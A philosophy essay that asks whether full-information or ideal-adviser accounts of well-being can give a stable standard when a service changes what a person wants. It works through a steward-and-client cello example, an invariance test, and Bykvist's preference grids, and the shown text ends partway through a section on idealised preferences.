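# Can Idealised or Reflectively Endorsed Preferences Fix a Person's Interests When Serving Them Changes What They Want?

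## Serving a person whose wants change with the service

Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what that person wants. People often want things out of ignorance or haste, so a common refinement uses idealised wants instead, meaning what the person would want with full information and clear thinking, or would approve after reflection. This refinement has a problem when someone acts for a person's sake over a long time. Parents, teachers, friends and governments change what people want while serving them. If a service is judged by a person's wants and also changes those wants, it changes the standard by which it is judged.

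Philosophers have discussed this difficulty since at least 1980, when Bricker observed in *Prudence* that people's values change throughout their lives, so a person's concept of the good at one time may clash radically with their concept at another. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), Bykvist described the problem as finding a stable standard of well-being when unstable preferences set the standard. He returned to the problem in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (2022), this time for changes within a single life, and Moreno rejected his answer in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (2025).

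### The steward and the client

A steward will fill a client's evenings for a year with either cello lessons or socialising. Before the year begins, the client thinks it over, knowing all the facts, and rates a life of cello practice 6 and a life of socialising 5. If the steward arranges socialising, a year later the client will rate socialising 9 and the cello 4. If the steward arranges lessons, the client will instead rate socialising 3 and the cello 8.

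| The client | Life of cello practice | Life of company |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 |
| After a year of company | 4 | 9 |
| After a year of lessons | 8 | 3 |

The first of two stipulations that make the case hard is that every rating is fully informed. At the start, the client knows what both lives are like and that the year will change her, and neither of the women she might become has forgotten or misunderstood anything. So her wants can't have changed because she discovered she had been wrong about the cello.

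The other stipulation is that ratings are comparable across her possible selves, so a 9 from the woman who has had a year of company expresses a stronger attitude than an 8 from the woman who has had a year of lessons. Philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense. Bykvist states his version of the problem without them and uses them only for the solutions that need them. The steward's difficulty doesn't depend on them either, because each woman's ranking of the two lives is enough to produce it.

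Whichever service the steward chooses, the client will look back, fully informed, and prefer the life she got by five points. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, explains why this kind of approval cannot show that the choice was right. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would never regret either choice. If the absence of regret proved that the chosen evening was better, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. The client's later approval fails to prove the steward right for the same reason. Her ratings at the start favour the cello by only one point, and it is not obvious why that lead should outweigh a five-point lead after the year.

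### Preferences, interests and subjectivism

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, for its own sake unless stated otherwise. If the client ranked the cello higher only because she hoped to earn money from it, she would be ranking it as a means. A person's interests are what makes their life go well for them; "well-being" and "a person's good" mean the same thing. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, separates the philosophical question of what is good or bad for someone in itself from whether a life is morally good or meaningful, and from what causes people to do well. Clean water, for example, is good for people and house fires are bad for them only because of what they lead to.

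Subjectivism about well-being is the view that something is good for a person because of that person's own attitudes towards it. In Parfit's example, a subjectivist holds that deception is bad for people because they want not to be deceived, whereas on what he calls an Objective List Theory, they want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them. The two sides could agree about what is good or bad for people in every actual case and still disagree about why.

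The order of explanation makes a practical difference to the steward. If the client's attitudes are what make company good for her, then a steward who changes those attitudes changes what is good for her as well as her opinion of it. An objectivist can reply that one of the two later versions of the client is mistaken about whether company is good for her.

The difficulty also affects some theories other than strict subjectivism. Moreno defines a wider family of theories on which attitudes at least partly determine well-being. Bykvist points out that some of these theories use preferences only to break ties between lives of equal worth, but must still specify whose preference breaks the tie. Cello practice and company could easily be tied in this way.

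### Changing the world and changing the preference

Somebody can bring a person's preferences and the world into line by changing either one. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, counts a preference as satisfied when the thing preferred is the case, whether or not the person notices or feels anything. Either change can therefore produce satisfaction. If Ann prefers an apple to a banana, somebody can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana she already has. If Ben is starving, somebody can feed him or persuade him to want to die. A theory that values only the amount of satisfaction provides no grounds for objecting to the persuasion.

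Changing a person's preference is sometimes kind, though. Zinke describes a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't fix. A good parent might try to interest her in painting, sport or punk music instead. And if a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one wants the sea and the other the mountains, nobody can satisfy both unless one of them comes to want something different.

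Zinke's preference adjustment machine is an extreme case of this method. It deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and installs the strongest possible preferences for whatever happens to be true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. Everyone on the machine has all their preferences perfectly satisfied, but most people would still not connect their friends to it. One might object that people also prefer that nobody tamper with their preferences, but Zinke answers that the machine can remove that preference first.

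Zinke then considers the rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. The rule fits the examples, but a theory that values only satisfaction gives no reason to put existing preferences first, and Zinke suspects that any reason would have to come from another value, such as autonomy. Applied to the client, the rule favours lessons, since she starts out preferring the cello and nothing prevents her from having it. But every option open to the steward also changes what she wants, and lessons will increase the cello's lead from one point to five.

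### A want created in order to be satisfied

Parfit describes a benefactor who creates a want solely to satisfy it. The benefactor injects someone with an addictive drug, and from then on the person wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour. The benefactor supplies plenty of the drug. The doses bring no pleasure or pain, and the rest of the person's life carries on as before.

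Parfit's example is aimed at what he calls Summative theories, which add up all of a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtract the frustrated ones. The person always regrets being an addict, but only mildly, while the desires for the drug are strong and return every morning. Satisfying them raises the total, so these theories count the injection as a benefit. Parfit finds this implausible. He argues that we can't simply ignore desires a person would prefer not to have, because someone in great pain would prefer not to have the desire to be out of it, and that desire surely counts. He proposes counting only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole, such as the addict's preference not to be an addict.

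Heathwood doubts that the doses in Parfit's example can be as neutral as Parfit stipulates, because on Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience that a person strongly wants while having it is pleasant. If the doses are pleasant, harmless and always available, the drug resembles morning coffee, and Heathwood suspects that much of the discomfort comes from the word "addiction". He may well be right about the word. But his reply in effect accepts that a benefactor does people good by giving them strong wants and then meeting them, which is the policy the example put in doubt.

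Bykvist counts only what a person positively favours, which rules out one easy version of the policy. If wanting something meant only preferring it to its absence, a benefactor could improve the life of someone in perfect health by making them want not to have a headache. The restriction is sensible, but it doesn't help with the client, who may positively favour both of her lives in each of her states.

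Parfit's repair doesn't solve the client's case either. It works because the addict's global preference is the same with the drug as without it. If the drug also made people glad to be addicts, their global preference would be against the injection beforehand and for it afterwards. The client's ratings are already global, because they are of whole lives, and they still reverse in this way.

### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

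Economists have argued over the same problem on a larger scale. In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) held that rich societies increasingly create wants by the process that satisfies them, because people want what their neighbours have bought and because producers advertise. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the man did nothing to bring on the demons, it makes sense for him to look for the goods. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and trying to appease them only stirs them up, reducing the demons might serve him better than finding more goods.

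Galbraith wrote, "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." More production may leave people no better off, because it also brings more wants to satisfy. He had no objection to wants with odd or even immoral origins, and thought that a society could have good reason to satisfy them.

Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1961 essay that DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from others, and that the innate ones are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, but he denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. Nobody felt a need for literature before someone produced it, and Hayek did not think this made his taste for Jane Austen any less important. He also saw nothing wrong with schools trying to instil a love of poetry in children.

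Hayek also argued that producers lack the power that Galbraith's wording suggests, because each producer is one influence among many and the consumer still chooses between rival offers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want.

Hayek's argument from competition does not excuse the steward, who alone fills the client's evenings for a year and knows in advance what she will come to want. His argument from literature does apply, because a love of the cello is no worse for having come from lessons. But the steward cannot justify the lessons by the love of the cello they produced, since a year of company could be justified at least as well by the wants it produced. Galbraith's objection therefore survives Hayek's reply on this point, and anyone who defends teaching poetry needs a reason beyond the fact that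 pupils end up liking it.

### The invariance test

The steward needs a ranking of the two lives that stays the same whichever life the steward provides. A simple test picks out the standards that supply one. Call the client's state before the service $s_0$. A service $a$ turns $s_0$ into a new state, $s_a$. An idealisation $I$ takes a state and returns a ranking of the options. The standard passes the invariance test if

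$$I(s_a) = I(s_b)$$

for all services $a$ and $b$ under consideration.

Let $I$ be full information and careful reflection. The client's ratings are already informed and considered, so idealising doesn't change them. The client would rank company first after a year of company, but the cello first after a year of lessons, so full information doesn't fix the client's interests. Bykvist's grids of attitudes have the same form. Each row gives the attitudes a person would have in one possible life, and a preference between two lives is invariant if every row ranks them in the same order.

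The test is for comparing accounts of interests, and passing it proves very little. "Company is always better" passes, but it is a silly standard. Failing the test doesn't show that an account is false, either. Perhaps company really is better for the woman who has had a year of it, the cello really is better for the woman who has had the lessons, and there is no further fact about which is better. But a steward can't use such an account to decide which to provide, because it gives a verdict only after one of them has been provided.

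*Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!* (2008) concludes from five counterexamples that an action's moral status can depend on whether anyone performs it. The counterexamples concern right and wrong rather than what is good for someone, so they don't apply directly to the invariance test. But they make it harder to assume invariance without argument.

The results also depend on which services the steward can choose from. If the only options are two cello teachers, the full-information standard might pass easily. If hypnosis is also an option, a standard that starts from the client's attitudes after the service is much less likely to pass.

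A standard can pass in four ways:

1. *The service alters only what idealising removes.* Suppose the steward puts the client off the cello by telling her, falsely, that her fingers are too stiff to learn. Full information removes the false belief, and with it the effect on her ranking. The stipulation that all her ratings are informed closes this route in the steward's case.

2. *Idealising leads to the same place from every start.* The two later women disagree, but enough information and reflection might bring them together. Bykvist is sceptical, because what people would want on learning all the facts depends on their psychological make-up, and that is what has changed. He allows that some disagreements would go away. A bachelor who favours marriage only on condition that he will still favour it once married will lose interest when he learns that he won't. Ideals are different. Someone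 who wants to be honest wants it even for a future in which they no longer care about honesty.

3. *The standard stays fixed to $s_0$.* Judge both services by $I(s_0)$ and the cello wins, 6 to 5, whatever the steward does. This passes trivially, since nothing that happens after the start counts. It also requires a definite ranking at the start, which a newborn child, for one, does not have.

4. *The ranking does not depend on the person.* If friendship or skill is good for people whatever they want, or if an impartial judge with fixed reactions does the ranking, then nothing the steward does to the client can move the standard. This gives up the subjectivist claim that her life goes well because of her own attitudes. A steward who relied on such a ranking might have to tell a client who hated her evenings that they were good for her all the same.

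## Ideal observers and ideal advisers

The best-known impartial judge with fixed reactions comes from Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture them all at once with complete vividness. The observer has no stake in any particular person or thing, feels no emotion towards anyone in particular and never reacts inconsistently, but is otherwise a normal human being. Firth excluded ethical knowledge because he was explaining what words such as "right" mean, and his explanation would have been circular if the observer already knew which acts were right.

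Firth's ideal observer was meant to judge right and wrong, but it could also rank lives by how good they are for the people living them. Firth improves the observer's knowledge, imagination and fairness, and otherwise leaves it with an ordinary human psychology. Only the observer's attitudes determine the ranking, so a person's love of company matters only as a fact the observer reacts to.

Subjectivists have generally preferred to imagine an improved version of the person whose good is in question and ask what that version would want. They disagree about which improvements to make, and the details matter to the steward's client because a steward can influence whatever the improvements leave unchanged.

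### From Sidgwick to Railton

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes his requirement that the forecast be "emotional as well as intellectual". The client must know that cello practice is repetitive and appreciate how the repetition will feel. Sidgwick's formula corrects her foresight but leaves her present tendencies to like and dislike things as they are, because the standard is what she would desire now, when she is about to choose.

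John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied the idea to whole plans of life. A person's good is the plan they would choose with "deliberative rationality", which means reflecting carefully, in the light of all the relevant facts, on what it would be like to carry out each plan. A few principles of rational choice first rule out some plans. For example, people should take effective means to their ends, and prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and more. But these principles don't settle what anyone should ultimately want. Rawls accepted that if a man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass, then counting them is his good. He also noticed that people who choose an occupation partly choose their later desires, and he held that they make this choice in the light of their existing desires, which in the client's case favour the cello by one point.

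Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), described a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, that a real person could at least begin. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures the available facts that bear on a desire, at the moments when they are relevant. Nobody may offer rewards, use evaluative language or rely on their own prestige. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment. A craving for money that began in a poor childhood might fade once the person had pictured often enough how little more money would add. Brandt also counted as rational those desires that take hold so early and firmly that no facts will change them. This is uncomfortable in the case of children, because whoever brings up a child may be able to instil such desires.

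*Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1982) distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi combined this distinction with a principle of "preference autonomy", on which a person's own wants are the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person. He thought that something people want can be bad for them only if it conflicts with their own deeper preferences. He also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, but that exclusion limits what other people owe someone and does not change which of the person's preferences are true.

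All these accounts rely on what an improved version of a person would want for themselves, and that version may have different needs from the actual person. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the showing times would be good for this person, but their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to work on difficult problems. That longing has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

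Railton avoided this difficulty in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking the improved person for advice. He imagines an improved version, A+, of an actual person, A. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, reasons faultlessly about means and ends, and knows everything about A's body, psychology, history and circumstances. Railton's test is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position, not what A+ wants for himself.

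In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear fluids would soon help with it and even a little with the homesickness. He can also see how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, but he would still want Lonnie to want them.

Railton thought that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about Lonnie that would lead Lonnie-Plus to form his wish, not because of the wish itself. He calls these facts the "reduction basis" of Lonnie's interest. They include Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. This is a problem in the client's case, because a year of lessons or company changes facts of this kind.

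### What the observer and the adviser would recommend

If the steward consults an observer who values skill and ranks a life of cello practice above a life of company, the observer will give the same answer before and after the year. The client's own adviser may not. At the start, the client already knows everything relevant, so her adviser shares her preference for the cello and recommends it. After a year of company, an adviser based on the woman she has become recommends company.

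| Judge | At the start | After a year of company | After a year of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer who prizes skill | Cello | Company is worse, so cello | Cello |
| The client's adviser | Cello | Company | Cello |

The observer passes the invariance test on two conditions. First, all ideal observers must agree, because Firth's formula depends on how *any* ideal observer would react. Normal human beings differ, so a second observer with every trait on Firth's list might prize friendship above skill, and the formula would then give the steward no answer. Second, the observer must rank complete lives, with the client's attitudes included in the description. Otherwise, an observer who cares about enjoyment would favour company for a client who has learned to enjoy company, and the cello for one who has learned to enjoy the cello.

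The adviser fails the test in the steward's case, but would pass in some others. If the steward had put the client off the cello by lying about her stiff fingers, the client's adviser would know the truth and disregard the effect of the lie. The adviser cancels whatever the steward achieved through the client's factual mistakes and keeps everything else. This prevents a steward from manufacturing a good result by deceiving the client, but a steward who works by practice, habit and good teaching doesn't need to deceive her.

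Railton says in a footnote that, strictly, something is good for a person at a given time if it would satisfy an interest whose basis exists at that time. He leaves aside the questions raised by changing interests. On this definition the advisers do not contradict one another, because the cello is good for the client this January and company may be good for her next January. But a steward making plans this January still needs to know how much next January's interests should count.

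Perhaps full knowledge would lead the later advisers to agree. Railton observes that people who differ markedly in their desires, for example about careers or styles of life, typically differ in their beliefs as well. If beliefs and desires vary together, then fixing all of a person's beliefs might largely fix their desires. Railton calls this a big "if". If beliefs and desires always varied together, the steward's case could not arise, because the two later women have the same complete information and would have to want the same things. But the pattern Railton observes could also arise because a way of life shapes beliefs and desires separately, and in that case correcting the beliefs would leave the desires as far apart as before.

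Informing someone can also change them. Railton compares this to an instrument disturbing what it measures, and warns that giving a person so much knowledge may alter the interests we hoped to discover. In Shemmer's example, someone's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the facts permit but do not require, and then wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person has no reason to agree. Informing the adviser has changed what the adviser wants, just as a service can change what a client wants.

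Shemmer also asks how advisers are supposed to turn their own wants into advice. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn something about John's goals and very little about the neighbour's good. An adviser might likewise have goals of his own for the actual person. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because a benevolent adviser is one who wants to promote the person's well-being, which the account was meant to define. Shemmer instead proposes requiring that somebody the actual person has reason to trust could, at least in principle, see the justification for the advice. He still concludes that the most defensible version of Railton's view clashes with ordinary intuitions about well-being. His requirement wouldn't help the steward much, because each of the client's possible advisers could justify her recommendation by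 pointing to how much the client will value the result.

In practice the steward has to guess what an adviser would say. The speaker in *Benefitting Friends and Idealized Theories of Well-Being* (2013), a recorded Oxford University talk, favours idealised theories but admits that they make it hard to know how to help a friend. The helper may know no more about the friend's ideal self than the friend does, and acting against people's preferences can itself harm them.

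### A good that leaves the person cold

The observer's steadiness has a drawback. Suppose the steward could also fill the client's evenings with heraldry, which bores her now and would bore her just as much after a year. An observer who values learning might rank heraldry first, and the client's boredom would not change that ranking.

Railton objected to goods of this kind in *Facts and Values* (1986). He held that what is valuable for a person must connect with what the person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive. He thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage the person in any such way. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) describes a similar intuition behind desire-based theories, that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to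 their own. Fanciullo takes Railton's passage as his starting point in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, and notes that many philosophers think it expresses something true but disagree about how to understand it.

The remark counts against heraldry, but it helps much less in choosing between the cello and company, because both attract the client to some degree in all three of her states. Engagement is a minimum requirement here, and two lives that both meet it may still differ in value.

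If a year of heraldry would make the client love heraldry, whether the good is alien to her depends on when the attraction must exist. If it must exist before the service begins, the constraint excludes anything a person has to learn to love, which would rule out much of what parents and teachers do. If it can come afterwards, a steward who is good enough at changing people can satisfy the constraint with almost any activity. Railton refers to what a person *would* find attractive, but this leaves open whether the change that produces the attraction may be more than an increase in knowledge.

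Ideal adviser theories face a version of the worry too. Rosati pointed out that a person may deny that her fully informed self is really her. Sobel thinks critics exaggerate how strange informed wants are. He might like butter pecan ice cream if he tried it, and he thinks this is enough to show that the flavour suits him, even if he doesn't want it now. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse to ask because the desires they might form after hearing the answer would be alien to them.

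### Whether one mind could know every life

All the accounts that improve the person assume that somebody can appreciate what each available life would be like. Velleman, Sobel, Rosati and Loeb attacked this assumption in papers from 1988 to 1995. Velleman, writing about Brandt, pointed out that the same facts can move a person differently when presented in words, pictures or figures. "Vividly informed" therefore doesn't describe a single condition, and someone has to choose which presentation counts.

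Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. His argument starts from the claims that some lives can be judged properly only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as they otherwise would have. For example, a person has many possible first kisses, but someone who has experienced several of them can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would.

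One repair is to let the ideal adviser live the lives one after another. But each life would affect how she experiences the next. She would experience the last life as someone with a long and peculiar history, which the actual person living that life would not have.

Another repair is to give the adviser amnesia after every life, so that she begins each one fresh, and to restore all her memories at the end. Sobel found two faults in this version. Suddenly remembering a life is unlike living it, and the adviser who remembers it has an outlook formed by every other life as well, so she may misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but crazy88 and the co-author observe that any sane adviser may then be too different from the original person to speak for them.

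These faults matter to the steward because the client's adviser can know either life from the inside only by living it, and living it makes the client prefer it. Amnesia keeps the two experiences apart for a time, but once both memories return, the adviser has to rank the lives from some third outlook. Producing that outlook takes a series of drastic services, including both of the services the steward needs the adviser to judge, which makes the adviser's ranking awkward to rely on.

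Loeb's criticisms were more empirical. According to *Against utilitarianism*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, Loeb argued that learning enough would take lifetimes and that people's judgements might keep changing as they learned more. A theory also could not sensibly limit the information to the science of the person's own day, because what is good for someone would then depend implausibly on when they lived.

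Gwern answers that Sobel's argument requires the ideal judge never to err, which is more than we ask of any other way of making moral decisions. Some academic replies are similar in spirit. Campbell, in a 2006 thesis, compared lives two at a time and accepted a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Beaulieu argued in 1997 that a good enough memory would let someone appreciate conflicting points of view. Tupa, also in 2006, doubted that a judge must take up the point of view of the person living a life to assess it, since knowing facts about the life may be enough.

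A standard of infallibility is too strict for someone who has to choose between two ways of filling a year of evenings, and the steward can reasonably settle for less than the experience of every possible life. But tolerating small errors doesn't deal with the client's reversal, because the gap is five points in each direction and neither of her later selves is making an error.

Sobel raised the reversal directly in what crazy88 and the co-author call the "too many voices" objection. A person's outlook changes over time, so each person has a series of ideal advisers who may disagree. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to trade one adviser's views against another's. Sobel also feared that an adviser who had known perfection might conclude that the limited actual person would be better off dead, as someone might misjudge life after a brain injury by comparing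 it with life before.

The post's proposed remedy for disagreement comes from work on AI. Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if, among other things, people knew more and thought faster. To estimate this for one individual, crazy88 and the co-author would simulate many versions of the person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade in a parliament. They offer this as a way to find out what is good for someone, so small errors are acceptable, as they would not be in a definition.

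In the client's case the result depends on who the members are. A parliament made up of the client at the start, the client after company and the client after lessons would vote two to one for the cello. If it had two more members who had spent the year in company, it would vote three to two against. The steward could fix the membership before the year begins, and the parliament would then pass the invariance test, but all the difficulty would lie in choosing the members.

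### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why, if things are good for people because people want them, only improved wants should count.

Enoch compared improving someone's wants to checking a watch's battery. Checking the battery makes sense because a working watch is a better guide to the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to check the battery. Similarly, it makes sense to improve someone's wants if those wants are evidence about what is good for the person. Subjectivists can't justify improving them this way, because on their view wants make things good for the person.

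Enoch considered other reasons for idealising and found them inadequate. Idealised accounts may fit our judgements about cases better, but many theories could do that, and without some further rationale the idealising looks designed to produce the desired result. David Lewis had pointed to ordinary practice, since people who are unsure whether something would be good for them often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that the best explanation of this practice is that they believe, perhaps only implicitly and perhaps falsely, that there is an independent fact to discover. He conceded that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary thinking about value is in a better position. Sobel calls this a large concession, because several prominent defenders of idealising, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, presented their accounts in that spirit.

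Sobel found the suspicion of rigging implausible because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want, and anyone trying to guarantee particular answers would have picked a more convenient procedure. His own explanation is that information shows a person what the option is really like.

Sobel illustrates this with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tasters might clean their palates between flavours, taste each flavour when equally hungry, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not count against whichever comes first. The people who design the test don't need to know the answer in advance, and could run it double-blind. Each precaution simply gives the taster a more accurate impression of the flavour. Without such an impression, he argues, a desire is in a sense not for the option at all. He mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school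 sweetheart without knowing that the two of them are incompatible. She wants the marriage she falsely imagines, which she cannot have.

One might object that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, so the information only helps her find the means to it. Sobel acknowledges that the example can be read this way, but points out that Enoch doesn't rely on the distinction between means and ends. I think Sobel's answer to Enoch succeeds, at least for wants that rest on a false picture, because a subjectivist can care about accuracy without believing in any independent truth about what is good for the person.

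Sobel's answer cannot supply the stability that Enoch's watch analogy would have provided. If there is an independent truth about which evenings are better for the client, then a steward who changes her wants has tampered with the watch without changing the time, and the two later women disagree because at least one of them is mistaken. That stability is limited, though, because a truth can be independent of someone's wants and still depend on other things the steward changes. A year of lessons might develop a real talent in the client, and an objectivist could hold that the cello had become better for her as a result.

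Sobel's account has nothing comparable to keep the standard fixed. Suppose the client prefers vanilla at first, and the steward serves her butter pecan every evening until she prefers that. A careful test would favor vanilla at the start and butter pecan a year later. Cleaning her palate removes the toothpaste that kept her from tasting the ice cream properly, but it doesn't remove the acquired taste. On Sobel's rationale it shouldn't, because her liking for butter pecan no longer involves any mistake about what it is like. Both results are therefore accurate, even though they conflict.

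The same distinction limits the parental advice "try it, you might like it", which Sobel quotes with approval. If a child would like a food at the first proper taste, the parent is helping the child discover something, but if the child will like it only after months of eating it, the parent is partly creating the preference that will later justify the meals. Most parents do both, and it is often impossible to tell which has happened.

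Some philosophers have sought a subjectivism without idealisation. Donald Hubin grants authority only to people's actual desires for things for their own sake. If someone is disappointed on getting what they thought they wanted, he takes this as a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch objects that Hubin also needs to explain why some desires count and others do not. The client presents a different problem for Hubin. She actually wants the cello and company for their own sake, but the service still changes these preferences.

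Dorsey argues that the heart of subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, although most subjectivists have idealised them in the wrong way. Eden Lin disagrees in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019). On Lin's view, which needs no imaginary adviser, how good something is for a person in a given course of events depends on their attitudes in that same course of events. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, but if they would like it when they ate it, then it is good for them in the course of events in which they eat it.

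In the steward's case, this means judging company by the attitudes the client has in a life of company, and the cello by those she has in a life of cello practice. Company scores 9 and the cello 8, whichever service the steward goes on to provide. But if the lessons had made her love the cello two points more, the cello would have scored higher.

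## Preferences that depend on the life being led

In 2007, before Lin, Bykvist defended a similar way of comparing lives, which scores each life by the attitudes a person would have while leading it. He first considered several other ways of using changing preferences to decide which life is better. The steward might try any of those alternatives, so Bykvist's reasons for rejecting them matter here too.

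He begins with a philosopher who must choose between a teaching job in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever she chooses, she will come to prefer it to the other. His other example is a person considering marriage. If she married, she would develop perfectionist ideas that her marriage could not live up to, and she would then prefer to be single. If she stayed single, she would have less exacting standards and prefer to be married.

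The philosopher will prefer whichever life she gets, while the unmarried person will prefer the alternative. Like the philosopher, the steward's client will prefer the life she gets, but someone else chooses it for her.

### Reading the grid

Bykvist sets out such cases in a grid. A row gives the attitudes a person would hold in one possible world, meaning one complete way that things could go. A column gives the attitudes she might hold towards one particular life. A positive number means that she favours the life, a negative number that she is against it, and zero that she is neutral. This grid could represent the philosopher's choice:

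| | Life in $w_1$ | Life in $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes held in $w_1$ | 0 | −2 |
| Attitudes held in $w_2$ | 6 | 8 |

In $w_1$ she is neutral about the life she leads and against the other one, so she prefers the life she has. In $w_2$ she favours both lives, but again prefers the one she has. The diagonal from top left to bottom right (0 and 8) shows her attitude towards each life while she is leading it.

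The grid simplifies real lives considerably. All the lives are equally long, and a person's attitudes and their strength stay the same throughout each life. She has some attitude towards every life as a whole. Her wants are also already coherent, autonomous and concerned with herself, so confusion or manipulation can't explain the reversals.

### Two plausible principles that conflict

The number in row $i$ and column $j$, $u_{i,j}$, represents the person's attitude in world $i$ towards her life in world $j$. Most people who think that attitudes determine well-being would accept both of the following principles.

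- *World-Bound Well-Being*: a life is good for a person exactly when she would favour it while leading it. Life $i$ is good for her if and only if $u_{i,i} > 0$.
- *Dominance*: if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the first is better for her. Life $i$ is better than life $j$ if $u_{i,i} > u_{i,j}$ and $u_{j,i} > u_{j,j}$.

Bykvist shows that they contradict each other in this case:

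| | Life in $w_1$ | Life in $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes held in $w_1$ | 0 | −2 |
| Attitudes held in $w_2$ | 8 | 6 |

To picture it, suppose that $w_1$ is a life in someone's home village and $w_2$ is a life in the city. If she stays, village life leaves her cold and the thought of the city puts her off. If she moves, she becomes more enthusiastic about both lives but remains fonder of the village. The contradiction then follows in five steps:

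1. In $w_1$ she rates village life 0, so she doesn't favour it. By World-Bound Well-Being, village life is not good for her.
2. In $w_2$ she rates city life 6, so she favours it. By World-Bound Well-Being, city life is good for her.
3. A life that isn't good for her can't leave her better off than a life that is. Village life is therefore not better for her than city life.
4. In $w_1$ she prefers the village by 0 to −2, and in $w_2$ she prefers it by 8 to 6. By Dominance, village life is better for her than city life.
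5. Village life both is and is not better for her than city life.

The argument relies only on the order of the numbers within each row and on whether the numbers on the diagonal are above zero. *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010) gives a later version, in which the second commitment is that people must prefer what is better for them. The village case is also a problem for that claim, because she prefers the village in both worlds, even though a life that is good for her is surely better than one that isn't.

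This is a problem for anyone who hopes to defend idealised preferences by showing that they converge. The villager ranks the village first wherever she lives, so her preferences converge and her ranking passes the invariance test. But a steward who followed it would give her a life she doesn't care for and deny her one she would like.

Dominance also has a fault of its own. Suppose there are three possible lives, and the person ranks them as follows:

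- in $w_1$: life 3, then life 1, then life 2
- in $w_2$: life 1, then life 2, then life 3
- in $w_3$: life 2, then life 3, then life 1

Each of these rankings is coherent. But she prefers life 1 to life 2 in both $w_1$ and $w_2$, so Dominance implies that life 1 is better than life 2. It likewise implies that life 2 is better than life 3 and that life 3 is better than life 1, so a steward who followed Dominance could never identify a best life.

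Some philosophers and economists would rather give up World-Bound Well-Being and talk only about which lives are better than others, not which are good. Bykvist replies with an example of a person who could lead either of two lives. She would detest both lives if she led the first, rating each at −20, and love both if she led the second, rating each at 20. She is indifferent between them in either case, so her comparisons imply that the lives are equally good, although she would hate the first while living it and love the second. This seems a decisive reason not to rely on comparisons alone.

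### What better information can change

A defender of idealised preferences may object that the villager's and the philosopher's preferences have not been idealised enough. Bykvist considers three versions of this objection. The simplest requires full information and sound reasoning about means and ends, but what someone would want under those conditions still depends on her character, which may change with the life she chooses.

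In the second version, each possible self also knows about her other possible attitudes. This knowledge removes the desire of the bachelor mentioned earlier, who favours marriage only if he would still favour it once married.

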